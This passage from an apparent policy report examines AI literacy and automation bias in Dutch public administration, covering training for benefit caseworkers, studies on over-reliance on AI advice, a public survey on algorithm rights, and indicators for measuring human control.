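4. **Evaluate.** Check regularly whether the organisation has met its goals, and report the results to management.

The register of data processing that the GDPR requires is a good starting point for the list. The Ministerie van BZK's *AI Verordening Blauwdruk Geletterdheidsprogramma*, a blueprint for literacy programmes, also recommends impact assessments and internal algorithm registers. Staff who do not work with a system need to know only that the organisation uses it and why.

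For its October guide, *Building AI literacy* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked organisations about their experience. Many were still at an early stage, and few monitored their progress. Often a single interested employee had started the work. The authority therefore puts more emphasis on directors, who need to know enough themselves to see why training deserves money. It also suggests appointing specialists whom colleagues can consult. PBLQ likewise found that organisations depended on enthusiasts, and heard that training can be out of date within months.

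Measurement is the weakest part of the plan. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests surveying staff at the start and then every year. A survey is cheap and can show which staff don't know the override button exists. But the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment could not accurately report how much they relied on the computer's advice. An office that wants to know whether its reviewers have improved therefore has to give them wrong outputs and see what they do.

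### A course for a benefits reviewer

Suppose the benefit office wants to train the eight caseworkers who review its risk scores. Training based on the authority's steps could take about 30 hours per person and should begin with a test.

Before any teaching, each caseworker reviews 20 fictitious files, five of which have a wrong output. This takes almost seven hours at the normal 20 minutes per file. The trainer should explain that only about 5% of outputs are wrong in real work, because the course could otherwise lead caseworkers to overestimate how often the system makes mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), an experiment with 577 people, participants first saw an AI system make errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks. The more errors they had seen, the less they were willing to pay for its help.

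The next four hours are for instruction. The caseworkers learn that a score of 71 is based on a comparison with old files and is not evidence that the applicant did anything wrong. They learn which data the model uses, which it lacks (such as pay slips), and which mistakes it has made before. The trainer explains how wrong refusals and wrong grants affect applicants, who may have to repay money they were wrongly granted. The caseworkers also need to know which decisions are theirs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, stresses that people must be able to recognize these decisions even when the AI confidently offers to make them.

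Twelve hours of practice follow, with files based on the office's own complaints, successful objections and logs. For each file, the caseworker notes a provisional answer, looks at the output and decides. The trainer then gives her the correct answer and points to the document that settles it. One file might contain the income of someone with the same name as the applicant. In another, the score looks absurd but is right, because the applicant left out a second job. She also practises tasks she may rarely do at work: changing an output in the software, phoning an applicant and reporting a fault that affects many files.

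Finally, each caseworker reviews 20 new files. Five of the outputs are again wrong, some in ways the course did not cover. The office has to count both the errors she catches and the correct outputs she changes, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends. The invented results below show why. Together, the eight caseworkers see 40 wrong outputs and 120 correct ones in each test.

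| | Before the course | After a course that mostly makes them suspicious | After a course that helps them tell right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, of 40 | 16 | 28 | 24 |
| Correct outputs changed, of 120 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| Errors left in 1,000 real files, if 50 outputs are wrong and reviewers work as they did in the test | 54 | 158 | 28 |

The suspicious reviewers catch the most errors, but their final decisions contain almost three times as many errors as before the course, so an office that reported only the detection rate would wrongly rank this course as its best. These reviewers change 15% of correct outputs, and correct outputs are so common in real work that this adds far more errors than catching another 15 removes.

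The test is too small to grade individuals, so the office should use each caseworker's results for feedback and the combined results to judge the course. The office also needs to plant errors in ordinary work a few months later, because people in a test know they are being watched. The course takes about 235 hours for eight people, nearly a quarter of the time they spend on reviews in a month. The office would have to spread it out or hire temporary staff, and repeat part of the practice after each major update.

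### Trained physicians who received bad advice

A 2025 trial shows that people can still be prone to automation bias even after a fairly long course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside other sources.

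The researchers randomly gave half of the physicians the original recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

| | Original advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
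| Cases with the correct main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate the harm in the cases with bad advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases in which both got sound advice, the whole loss came from the other three, where the reasoning score fell by about 28 points. Using the recommendations was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

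The trial does not show whether the course helped, because all 44 physicians had taken it and the researchers randomised only the errors. Physicians without the course might have lost 14 points or 30. The sample was also small, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns from seeing a patient in person.

The same team ran another trial in 2026, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating from three other language models for each case. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% interval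 1.4 to 13.9).

A benefit office could conclude from this that a course works better when combined with a warning at the right moment. But the physicians got the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which helped. The physicians may also have moved their trust from ChatGPT to the traffic light. If all the models make the same mistake, the light turns green for a wrong diagnosis, and a reviewer who has learned to rely on it may look less carefully than before.

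Two other studies compare groups that already differed in training or experience. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that cadets at West Point, the American military academy, followed incorrect AI advice less often than the general public did (3.9% against 9.0%). But the cadets were no more willing to accept correct advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled people with AI experience less often than people without it (32.3% against 40.2%). But the experienced participants were also slightly less likely to change their minds when they were wrong and the AI was right (47.1% against 51.0%).

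Neither study can isolate the effect of training, because West Point selects its cadets and people who choose to use AI may differ from others in many ways. Still, the results fit the invented figures for the suspicious reviewers. Knowing more about AI can make people resist its advice in general without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

### General lessons or practice on real errors

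With general lessons, one trainer can teach hundreds of people, and the knowledge still applies when the office replaces its software. The lessons can also explain automation bias to a caseworker who might not otherwise see why she should open the file first. Their effect on actual review is less certain. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a trial of a general lesson for the public, found that participants reported higher AI literacy than a control group, but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. A caseworker could likewise score well on a questionnaire and still accept the figure of €1,650 a month for the fruit picker.

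Practice on the system's own errors is closer to the job than general examples of AI mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* notes that people find it hard to predict an AI system's performance on one task from its performance on another. Examples of a chatbot inventing a football result will therefore not teach caseworkers when to distrust an income figure. Practice also gives caseworkers feedback they seldom get in ordinary work, because applicants who give up after a mistake never tell them about it.

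Reviewers who train on examples of an algorithm's mistakes may learn to recognise only those kinds of mistakes. If every error in the course involves seasonal income, they may check pay slips carefully but overlook an address that belongs to someone else. The practice material also goes out of date faster than a general lesson, because the provider may fix old faults and introduce new ones in a single update. An office can limit both problems by adding recent errors every few months and always including a few unfamiliar ones.

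None of the trials described here compares practice with a general lesson for professionals, so the evidence for preferring practice is indirect. Some courses combine the two. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. A benefit office with little money should probably keep the lecture to an hour or two and use the rest of the training time for practice.

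A large agency could test for itself how well different kinds of training work. Suppose it has 200 reviewers and can train only 100 this spring. It could choose the first 100 by lot, give half of them general lessons and the other half practice with feedback, and plant the same errors in all 200 reviewers' work in the summer. The untrained 100 would serve as the comparison group, and in the autumn they would take whichever course had worked better. This would cost little more than training everyone in two rounds. If colleagues are likely to pass on what they learned, the agency should assign whole teams by lot rather than individuals.

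### When a course is the wrong remedy

Managers may favour training because it is easy to announce and leaves budgets, targets and contracts unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Caseworkers do not control these factors, and a training course does not change them.

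To find out whether reviewers miss errors because they lack knowledge, an office can compare their results in training and at work. Suppose they catch 70% of wrong outputs in the final test, where they have 20 minutes per file, but only 20% of similar errors planted in their ordinary work. Some of that gap is normal, because people concentrate harder during a test and errors are more frequent there. But a gap this large suggests that they know how to recognise the mistakes and that something at work prevents them from catching them.

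The office can test for a lack of time by giving a few reviewers half their usual number of files for two weeks. If they catch many more planted errors, the office should reduce the workload. To test for a lack of authority, someone outside the line of management could ask reviewers about the errors they missed. If a caseworker says she saw a mistake but left it because her manager dislikes overrides, she does not need more training. Her manager might need some, but a written rule that protects overrides would help more. Training can also discourage overrides, as in Poland's job centres, where a trainer was among those who told advisers not to change the profiles.

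If reviewers also miss the errors in the classroom, more training may help, but the office should first check whether the reviewers could have found them. A course can't teach a caseworker to spot seasonal income in a file without pay slips, and a trainer can't explain how a model reaches its scores if nobody at the office or the provider knows. The office has to change the file or the model instead.

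Fixing the system is also better than training its users when the same mistake keeps recurring. If the office spent 235 hours teaching eight people to look out for the division by twelve, they would still miss cases that a single correction by the provider would prevent. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer in the Robodebt case, already understood what was wrong with the scheme and needed her superiors to act on what she told them.

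## Informing and educating the public

A trained caseworker can correct the fruit picker's refusal only if the fruit picker suspects a mistake and knows she can ask about it. In April 2025, the research firm Invior surveyed people in the Netherlands about this for the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which published the results a year later. According to PPC Land, Invior invited 10,000 members of its online panel, and 1,480 completed the questionnaire. In May, it held three online focus groups with 21 people in total.

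### What people recognise

Invior described six situations and asked how likely it was that algorithms processing personal data lay behind them. These are five of them:

| Situation | Respondents who thought this probable or very probable |
|---|---|
| Someone looks at party supplies online and then sees advertising for them on social media | 87% |
| A webshop's chatbot processes personal data | 68% |
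| Security cameras in a shopping centre flag someone as a suspect | 50% |
| Several large companies reject the same job applicant | 39% |
| A home seeker who has waited for years never gets an invitation to a viewing | 36% |

People recognise an algorithm most easily when they can see its output, such as an advertisement for balloons. Job applicants and people looking for a home have far more to lose, but they are less likely to recognise an algorithm because they notice only that nothing happens.

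A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that people are wrong. Most people who wait years for a home probably do so because homes are scarce, not because of a software error. The answers on recruitment are harder to defend. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reported in 2020 that more than one in ten employers used algorithms to select or assess applicants, and that the practice was common among larger organisations. In February 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the use of AI in recruitment was growing strongly, with examples ranging from writing job advertisements to video interviews by virtual recruiters.

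Most respondents (57%) said they knew that algorithms process personal data and understood how, and another 36% said they knew that it happened but not how. In the focus groups, however, even people who thought they understood had only a general picture. Overall, 76% of respondents believed that they encountered algorithms every day. Only 44% of those who rated their digital skills lowest believed this, though they probably encounter algorithms about as often as anyone who applies for a loan or a home.

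### Real rights and an invented one

Most respondents knew about the older data rights: 89% knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data, 84% knew that it must inform them in advance, and 81% knew they could have data corrected or deleted. But 37% did not know about the right to human intervention in important automated decisions.

Invior also listed an invented right, the right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it was real. The two percentages are equal by coincidence, and the two groups are not necessarily the same people.

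The invented right allows a rough correction for guessing. Suppose that people who don't know whether a right exists say yes 37% of the time. If 63% said yes to human intervention, the share *k* who knew of that right satisfies *k* + 0.37 × (1 − *k*) = 0.63, so *k* may be about 41%. The same correction lowers the share who knew they could ask about their data only slightly, from 89% to about 83%. The correction may be too severe, because the invented right resembles Article 22 and some respondents may have half remembered that article.

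The misconception can also do harm. If the fruit picker demands that no computer process her application, the benefit office can rightly refuse, and she may conclude that she has no rights.

It is unclear who needs this information most, and the evidence for aiming a campaign only at people with few digital skills is weak. PPC Land reports that mistakes about rights were more common in that group, but also that 40% of the most skilled group wrongly believed they had no right to human oversight, slightly above the overall figure.

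### Who complains, and who answered the survey

Nineteen percent of respondents had experienced an unfavourable decision that an organisation could not explain, such as a job rejection, a blocked account, an unjustified fine or a refused loan. These decisions were not necessarily automated. Of the people affected, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the Dutch authority and 39% did not complain at all. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know that they could, 27% did not know where or how, 20% thought the matter was not serious enough and 18% saw no point.

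The last figures come from only about 281 respondents (19% of 1,480), of whom about 110 never complained. With so few people, chance alone could move the 31% by about nine percentage points in either direction.

PPC Land gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points for the survey as a whole, but this covers only random sampling error. It does not account for the 85% of invited panel members who did not complete the questionnaire, or for people who would never join an online panel. Invior weighted the answers by age and gender, which does not correct for differences in education or interest in the subject. People who care about algorithms were probably more willing to answer questions about them, so the general public may know even less than the survey suggests.

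A second survey, by the Dutch research consortium AlgoSoc, could serve as a check. It questioned around 4,000 people in each of five rounds between March 2024 and May 2026, using the LISS panel. The panel recruits households from randomly drawn addresses, so people can't sign themselves up. The survey covers health, justice and the media, so a ministry that wanted to use it as a baseline would have to ask for questions about rights and complaints to be added.

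### A campaign built around one action

A campaign to raise awareness of algorithms would add little for the 76% who already think they encounter them daily. It would be more useful to teach people who receive a refusal they don't understand to ask whether a computer was involved and to ask for a person to review the decision. Anyone can do this, whatever the legal basis of the decision. A slogan like "You have a right to a human" would be wrong for some decisions and would encourage belief in a general right that does not exist.

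The fruit picker needs this advice on the day her refusal arrives. Suppose 2,000 of a city's 100,000 adults receive a serious refusal each year, and a month of advertising reaches half of all adults. About 167 people would receive a refusal that month, and about 83 of them would have seen the campaign. Some people refused in later months may remember it, but a sentence in the refusal letter would go to all 2,000.

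A decision letter could say, "A computer helped us make this decision. If something looks wrong, phone 555 0142 and ask a person to check it." Dutch agencies don't yet mention automated selection in their decisions. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer in early 2025, the MP Kathmann argued that people whom the government selects for fraud checks by algorithm need transparency and a clear route to justice, and tabled a motion about it. People like Jason, the home seeker whose income the software got wrong, never receive a letter, so the housing organisation could put the notice on the page where they check their place on the waiting list.

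The survey can guide the choice of other channels, with some caution. In it, 43% of respondents wanted more information and 44% did not. Of those who did, 66% preferred a general website, 53% online campaigns, 39% television news, 36% newspapers, 25% evening sessions or lectures, 23% posters and leaflets, and 18% radio. Members of an online panel will favour the internet, and people who like the idea of a website may never visit it. The website could hold the details and a form for requesting a review, while libraries and social workers could explain the letter to people who struggle with it.

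Focus group participants remembered the Postbus 51 campaigns, the short broadcasts the Dutch government used for decades to explain civic matters, and wanted something similar. They also advised against a purely negative tone, and one of them said, "If you only frighten people, it does not land."

### Measuring whether the campaign worked

The Dutch data protection authority would need a new way to measure whether a public information campaign had helped anyone. Tilburg University and Berenschot's evaluation of the authority, *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2025), found that it could count complaints handled, fines and completed investigations, but had no way to measure their effect on people.

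Municipalities could test the sentence in the letter before anyone pays for advertising. In a hypothetical trial with 20 municipalities, ten chosen at random would add it to their refusals for three months.

| Over three months | Usual letter | Letter with the new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals sent | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| People who ask for a review | 200 | 320 |
| People who reach someone able to change the decision | 150 | 180 |
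| Decisions corrected | 45 | 54 |

Requests rise by 60%, but corrections rise by only 20%, because most of the extra callers do not get through. In both groups, 30% of those who reach the right person get a correction. If all 320 callers had reached the right person and that rate had held, the municipalities would have corrected 96 decisions. They should therefore staff the telephone line before they advertise it. They should also collect the same figures for the three months before the trial, to check whether the two groups already differed.

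Extra requests may also end up with the regulator. It received more than 13,500 complaints and tips about possible privacy violations in 2025, 75% more than the year before, according to *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's* (van Trigt, 2026). As the title indicates, many concerned cameras, which people can see. A successful campaign about invisible algorithms would generate more complaints and tips while the regulator's budget shrinks.

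Experience from other fields suggests that a public information campaign would have a modest effect. In a 2004 meta-analysis of American health campaigns in the media, Leslie Snyder and colleagues found small short-term effects on behaviour. The effects were largest for seat belt use, and campaigns with enforcement did better than those without. Fastening a seat belt is easier than disputing a benefit decision, so a campaign about algorithms may achieve less. If the enforcement result carries over, the authority could make its campaign more effective by checking the organisations that send refusals while telling people what to ask them.

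A short warning can help protect people against AI persuasion if they read it before the conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot that was instructed to change their political views. Some participants first read a paragraph warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale in the chatbot's direction. The warning reduced that movement by about 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

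The warning seems to have protected participants, and it did not significantly reduce their general trust in generative AI. But they read it immediately before the conversation and gave their opinions again immediately after. An advertisement seen three weeks earlier would probably have much less effect, which is another reason to put the advice in the letter.

### What schools can teach

Focus group participants of all ages wanted children to learn about data and algorithms as early as possible, the way they learn road safety. Algorithms already affect children. The Dutch Data Protection Authority noted in its winter 2023/2024 review that primary schools use software that adapts exercises to each pupil, and that profiles and predictions often don't fit a pupil's situation. A lesson for ten-year-olds could start with why the program gives one pupil easier sums than another, and whom a pupil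 can ask to change that. Teachers would have to know the answers, and the authority thought that their knowledge of AI also needed to improve.

In May 2025 the European Commission and the OECD presented a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. Its 22 competences fall into four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Countries can use this common list to build lessons, and the OECD plans to test 15-year-olds' media and AI literacy in its 2029 PISA study. Three of the four groups concern what pupils themselves do with AI, so a school that wants pupils to be able to contest an algorithmic decision should add practice in that, for example with a fictitious letter refusing a student grant.

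The number of schools that adopt a framework measures its reach, but to learn about its effect, researchers have to observe what pupils do after the lessons. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, in which they practised judging and improving questions to a chatbot. Two days later, all 116 solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

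| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils checked more, though their final answers were only slightly better. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed from the start. Another 27 workshop pupils were absent for the test, and two days is too short to know whether the habit lasts. Pupils' own ratings of their attitudes and thinking habits did not predict how they behaved or scored. A ministry that evaluates lessons with a questionnaire could therefore miss an improvement or report one that does not exist.

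A short lesson on ChatGPT did not clearly help students in Estonia judge its advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The students then did eight mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Those who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong advice, against 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct advice, against 19%, a statistically significant difference.

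Students with the longer text misjudged the advice on about 3.4 of the eight puzzles, compared with about 3.0 for the other students. Yet those with the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

The two studies are too different to compare directly, and a sample of 36 students is very small. The French pupils had two hours with a teacher and practised on real answers, while the Estonian students spent about four minutes reading. That difference would explain the results, and it fits the advice that courses for caseworkers should consist mostly of practice. But Puppart and Aru assigned students at random and Clerc and colleagues did not, so the less encouraging study has the stronger design in that respect.

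### Adult courses and help for older people

Finland's *Elements of AI* is the best-known AI course for adults. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched it in 2018 as a free online introduction with no entrance requirement, aiming to teach 1% of the Finnish population. More than a million people around the world have since signed up, which shows that many adults want to learn about AI.

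Sign-up numbers are a poor measure of people's control over automated decisions. Suppose 100,000 people sign up for a Dutch version of the course, 30,000 finish, and 3,000 of those receive an unfavourable automated decision in the following year. The course can then help at most 3,000 people contest such a decision, and only if it teaches them how. Voluntary courses also tend to attract people who are already comfortable with technology. A national programme that relied on such courses would miss many of the 44% in the Dutch survey who wanted no more information.

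In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested much shorter materials on people whom such courses may miss. They recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had not been to university, and analysed the answers of 592. One group watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, a second saw images with the same purpose, and a third saw neither. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health problems.

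For riskier problems, the average was 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, against 3.12 in the third group. For less risky problems, the groups did not differ. This is better than general distrust, because people were still willing to use the chatbot for questions where a mistake would do little harm. But the study measured intentions, and someone who wakes at night with chest pain may act differently. The subject also matters in the Netherlands, where two thirds of consumers thought it useful to get medical advice from generative AI, according to research cited in the Dutch authority's winter 2023/2024 review.

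*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends that education build on what people already know, hold their interest and be widely accessible. It also notes that a benchmark score of 85% means little to an ordinary user, who needs a simple summary of what to expect. For a fruit picker, that could be "the computer often gets irregular income wrong".

Many older people may benefit more from help with a particular letter than from a course. Dutch public libraries already run information points where anyone can get free help with online government services, and volunteers from the association SeniorWeb help older people with computers. Staff and volunteers could learn to check a refusal for the figures it is based on, the deadline, and the number to call. A retired bus driver whose housing benefit has stopped could then leave the library with an objection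 ready to send, without needing to understand machine learning.

Helping people in person at a library is slow, because each visitor may need half an hour. Visitors also have to show private documents to a stranger, and the help reaches only people who come in. A library can measure reach by counting its visitors, but to measure the effect of its help, it would have to phone a sample of them two months later and ask whether the decision had changed.

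### Whether knowledge gives control

The Dutch authority assumes that people who understand algorithms keep control over them. Some recent studies suggest that knowledge can also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who used ChatGPT generally overestimated their performance, and those with more AI literacy overestimated it more than novices did. The researchers compared people who already differed in AI literacy, so the result doesn't establish that lessons cause overconfidence, but it is a good reason not to treat confidence as a sign that a lesson worked.

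Telling people to be more distrustful doesn't seem to help either. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports on experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which participants sorted geometric shapes with help from an AI system whose advice got worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. The Estonian students had a similar problem. Unlike general advice to "be critical", the American warning explained why a chatbot might mislead people, and the Australian lessons helped people tell risky questions from harmless ones.

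Chatbots may also weaken people's sense of what they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested people on questions that the AI system almost always got wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people said they didn't know in 44% of answers without AI advice and 3% with it. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. When participants could earn money for correct answers, admissions of ignorance with AI advice rose only to 8%, and accuracy only to 16%.

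Someone who asks a chatbot whether her benefit refusal is correct could easily end up in this position. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that the income calculation is fine, she may let the deadline pass. Ordinary chatbots are right much more often than the one in the experiment, and the study leaves open whether people would give up their doubts as readily with a more reliable system. It also leaves open whether teaching people how language models fail would help.

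All of these studies concern people who use AI, but the fruit picker doesn't use the benefit office's risk model. She can't reject the model's advice because it goes to her caseworker. She can get the information she needs from a clear refusal letter, but not from a course on language models.

A municipality could test which kind of instruction better helps residents challenge a mistaken algorithmic decision. It could give 200 residents a fictitious refusal containing a wrong income figure, along with pay slips that reveal the mistake. Half would first take a one-hour lesson on algorithms, and the other half would get a half-page checklist for reading a refusal. The municipality would then count how many in each group found the error and contacted the right office. If the checklist worked as well as the lesson, the municipality could print it on the back of every refusal and save the cost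 of the course.

Even someone who finds the error depends on how the organisation responds. The Dutch tax service failed to demonstrate meaningful human intervention in 2026 and, according to Dagblad010, expects to need several more years to get data protection in order everywhere. A taxpayer who invokes her right today may therefore gain little.

### Who carries the burden

Critics can object that awareness campaigns leave the problem to the people least able to solve it. A fruit picker whose municipality uses a risk model did not choose the model, can't inspect it and can't refuse its use if she needs the money. After a campaign, the municipality can argue that she knew her rights and failed to use them. Checking for errors is also easier for a lawyer with a wrong tax assessment than for someone who works long days in an orchard and reads Dutch with difficulty.

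Participants in the focus groups admitted that they accept terms and conditions unread to get into an app, and one described a daughter who clicks "agree" without reading, as "her whole class does". Teaching the daughter to read the terms would not help her much, since her only alternative is to go without the app her friends use.

One objection to public campaigns is that the money would be better spent on inspectors. In their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026), Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom asked the new chair of the Dutch data protection authority to put more effort into enforcement, because organisations comply poorly with privacy law and European proposals for deregulation threaten that law. The public also seems to expect the authority to protect them. Nearly three quarters of survey respondents gave it the main responsibility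 for protecting their data from algorithms, although the law gives that responsibility to the organisations that use the algorithms. Participants doubted that those organisations could police themselves, which one compared to a butcher judging his own meat.

Many rights have no effect until someone uses them. The authority began the Uber case because drivers complained, and a regulator with limited staff will always depend partly on people reporting what they see. The benefit office may also never learn that the fruit picker earned nothing in January unless someone tells her that this matters.

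The survey gives a rough idea of what information alone could achieve. Of the 281 respondents with an unexplained decision, about 110 did not complain. If each gave one main reason, about 64 of them did not know that they could complain, or where or how. A perfectly effective campaign would produce new complaints from at most 23% of the people affected. That is a substantial share, and probably enough to justify adding a sentence to a letter. But that figure excludes everyone who had already complained without success and those who saw no point in complaining.

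Organisations can also protect people who know nothing about algorithms. If a benefit office has a competent caseworker check every intended refusal and phone applicants whose income varies, a fruit picker with seasonal earnings gets a correct decision without having seen an information campaign. Public information is most useful for the mistakes that these checks miss. A ministry with a limited budget should therefore pay first for the review of severe decisions, then for a helpline, and last for advertising the helpline.

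## Measuring whether people are in control

The authority's master plan proposes indicators of whether people gain any control from measures such as reviewers and a helpline. Progress would mean more knowledge and trust, more registered systems, fewer reported incidents, and more impact assessments and evaluations. The plan gives the direction in which each indicator should move, but no starting values or target figures for 2030.

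Such counts are easy to produce, and a very low one can be a useful warning. For example, a municipality that uses scan cars but lists no algorithms in the register should explain why. But all these indicators can improve while people lose control.

### Registered systems, incidents and assessments

A benefit office could add ten mail filters to the algorithm register and leave out the risk model that scores claimants. Its count would rise by ten, but claimants would be no better off. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that almost 20% of the register entries that organisations added or changed between June and December 2025 concerned secure email or anonymising documents, while only 15% concerned municipalities' core work in welfare and care.

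A count can also become a goal in itself. The Dutch lower house asked every ministry for a plan to register its impactful algorithms. In Ministerie van Algemene Zaken's *Brief van de minister-president, minister van Algemene Zaken* (2025), the prime minister says the final aim is a fuller register and reports that his ministry has one algorithm in it. Organisations under the economic affairs ministry had 19, according to Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Parliament can't judge either number without knowing how many algorithms each ministry uses.

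The share of algorithms in the register is a more useful measure. Ministries identified 370 algorithms while preparing for the AI Act. They and their agencies had 199 in the register in July 2025 and 232 in November. If both lists cover the same algorithms, which isn't certain, the share rose from 54% to 63%.

The plan's aim of fewer reported incidents conflicts with its aim of more registration. In the same review, the Dutch Data Protection Authority predicted that more registration, transparency and monitoring would probably bring hidden incidents to light. Reports can also fall while errors rise. Suppose an office makes 1,000 wrong decisions in one year and people report 200 of them. The next year it makes 1,500 and people report 150, because the complaints desk has moved to a web form that few can find. Reported incidents have fallen by a quarter even though errors have risen by half.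 Conversely, when the law obliges organisations to report certain incidents, the count will jump even if nothing has got worse.

An office could learn more by recording who discovered each incident. Its checks are probably working if its own staff found most of them, but probably not if journalists and lawyers did, even if the total number of incidents is low.

More impact assessments would be progress at the Dutch tax service, which had done a privacy assessment for only a small share of its selection models. But an office can copy one assessment for 20 systems, or write it after signing the contract. It should therefore report how many assessments led it to drop a variable, delay a launch or cancel a purchase. The plan's best indicator, though less prominent, is that periodic audits should show improvement, because an audit requires someone to examine the organisation. Even then, the auditor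 has to choose which systems to examine.

### Why knowledge and trust can conflict

KPMG has surveyed Dutch people's views of algorithms since 2019, when 46% knew the term. Each year it also asks whether their trust has risen or fallen.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the term "algorithm" | 50% | 63% | 71% | 84% | Not asked |
| Say their trust rose | 12% | 6% | 7% | 17% | 31% |
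| Say their trust fell | 15% | 24% | 22% | 17% | 15% |

Until 2023, people heard more about algorithms but liked them less, so a government with targets for both knowledge and trust would have met only the knowledge target. KPMG's *Algoritme vertrouwensmonitor 2024* (2025) found that by December 2024, more people once again thought algorithms were good for society than thought they were bad. Average trust then rose from 5.3 to 5.8 out of 10 in KPMG's *AI vertrouwensmonitor 2025* (2025). This rise is uncertain, because the 2025 survey asked about "AI" instead of algorithms and included only people who knew that term.

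News coverage may explain much of this. KPMG's *Algoritme vertrouwensmonitor 2022* suggested that media attention was making algorithms both better known and less trusted. One explanation KPMG offered for the recovery in 2024 was the absence of major incidents. Yet trust evidently recovered while organisations were still dealing with old mistakes. That summer, the Dutch Data Protection Authority noted that the government had apologised for discrimination by DUO, the student finance agency, which had used an algorithm to select students for fraud checks.

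Knowing about algorithms also seems to make people more positive about some of their effects and more critical of others. In KPMG's *Algoritme vertrouwensmonitor 2023* (2023), people who knew the term "algorithm" agreed more often than those who didn't that algorithms contribute to technological progress (48% against 32%), but they also more often denied that algorithms contribute to a fair world (47% against 24%). Education may explain part of the difference, since people with an academic or higher vocational education were far more likely to know the term.

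The 2024 survey found that people who felt they understood the opportunities and risks also trusted algorithms more, and KPMG concluded that understanding leads to trust. That is possible, but people rated their own understanding and trust at the same time, and enthusiasts may rate themselves highly on both.

Learning more about algorithms should raise people's trust in them only if the algorithms deserve it. Suppose a municipality uses ten algorithms, of which six work well and four are faulty. Residents who know nothing about them give each a 7 for trust. Residents who know them well give the good ones an 8 and the faulty ones a 3, for a lower average of 6. The municipality could raise this score by repairing the faulty algorithms or, more cheaply, by keeping quiet about them.

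More trust can also mean less checking. In 2024, KPMG asked people to imagine that they had often used ChatGPT with good results and found no obvious mistakes. Only 63% said they would always keep checking its answers. In 2025, 72% of users said they regularly checked AI's answers, but the two questions are too different for the results to show a trend. People are also poor judges of how much they rely on a computer.

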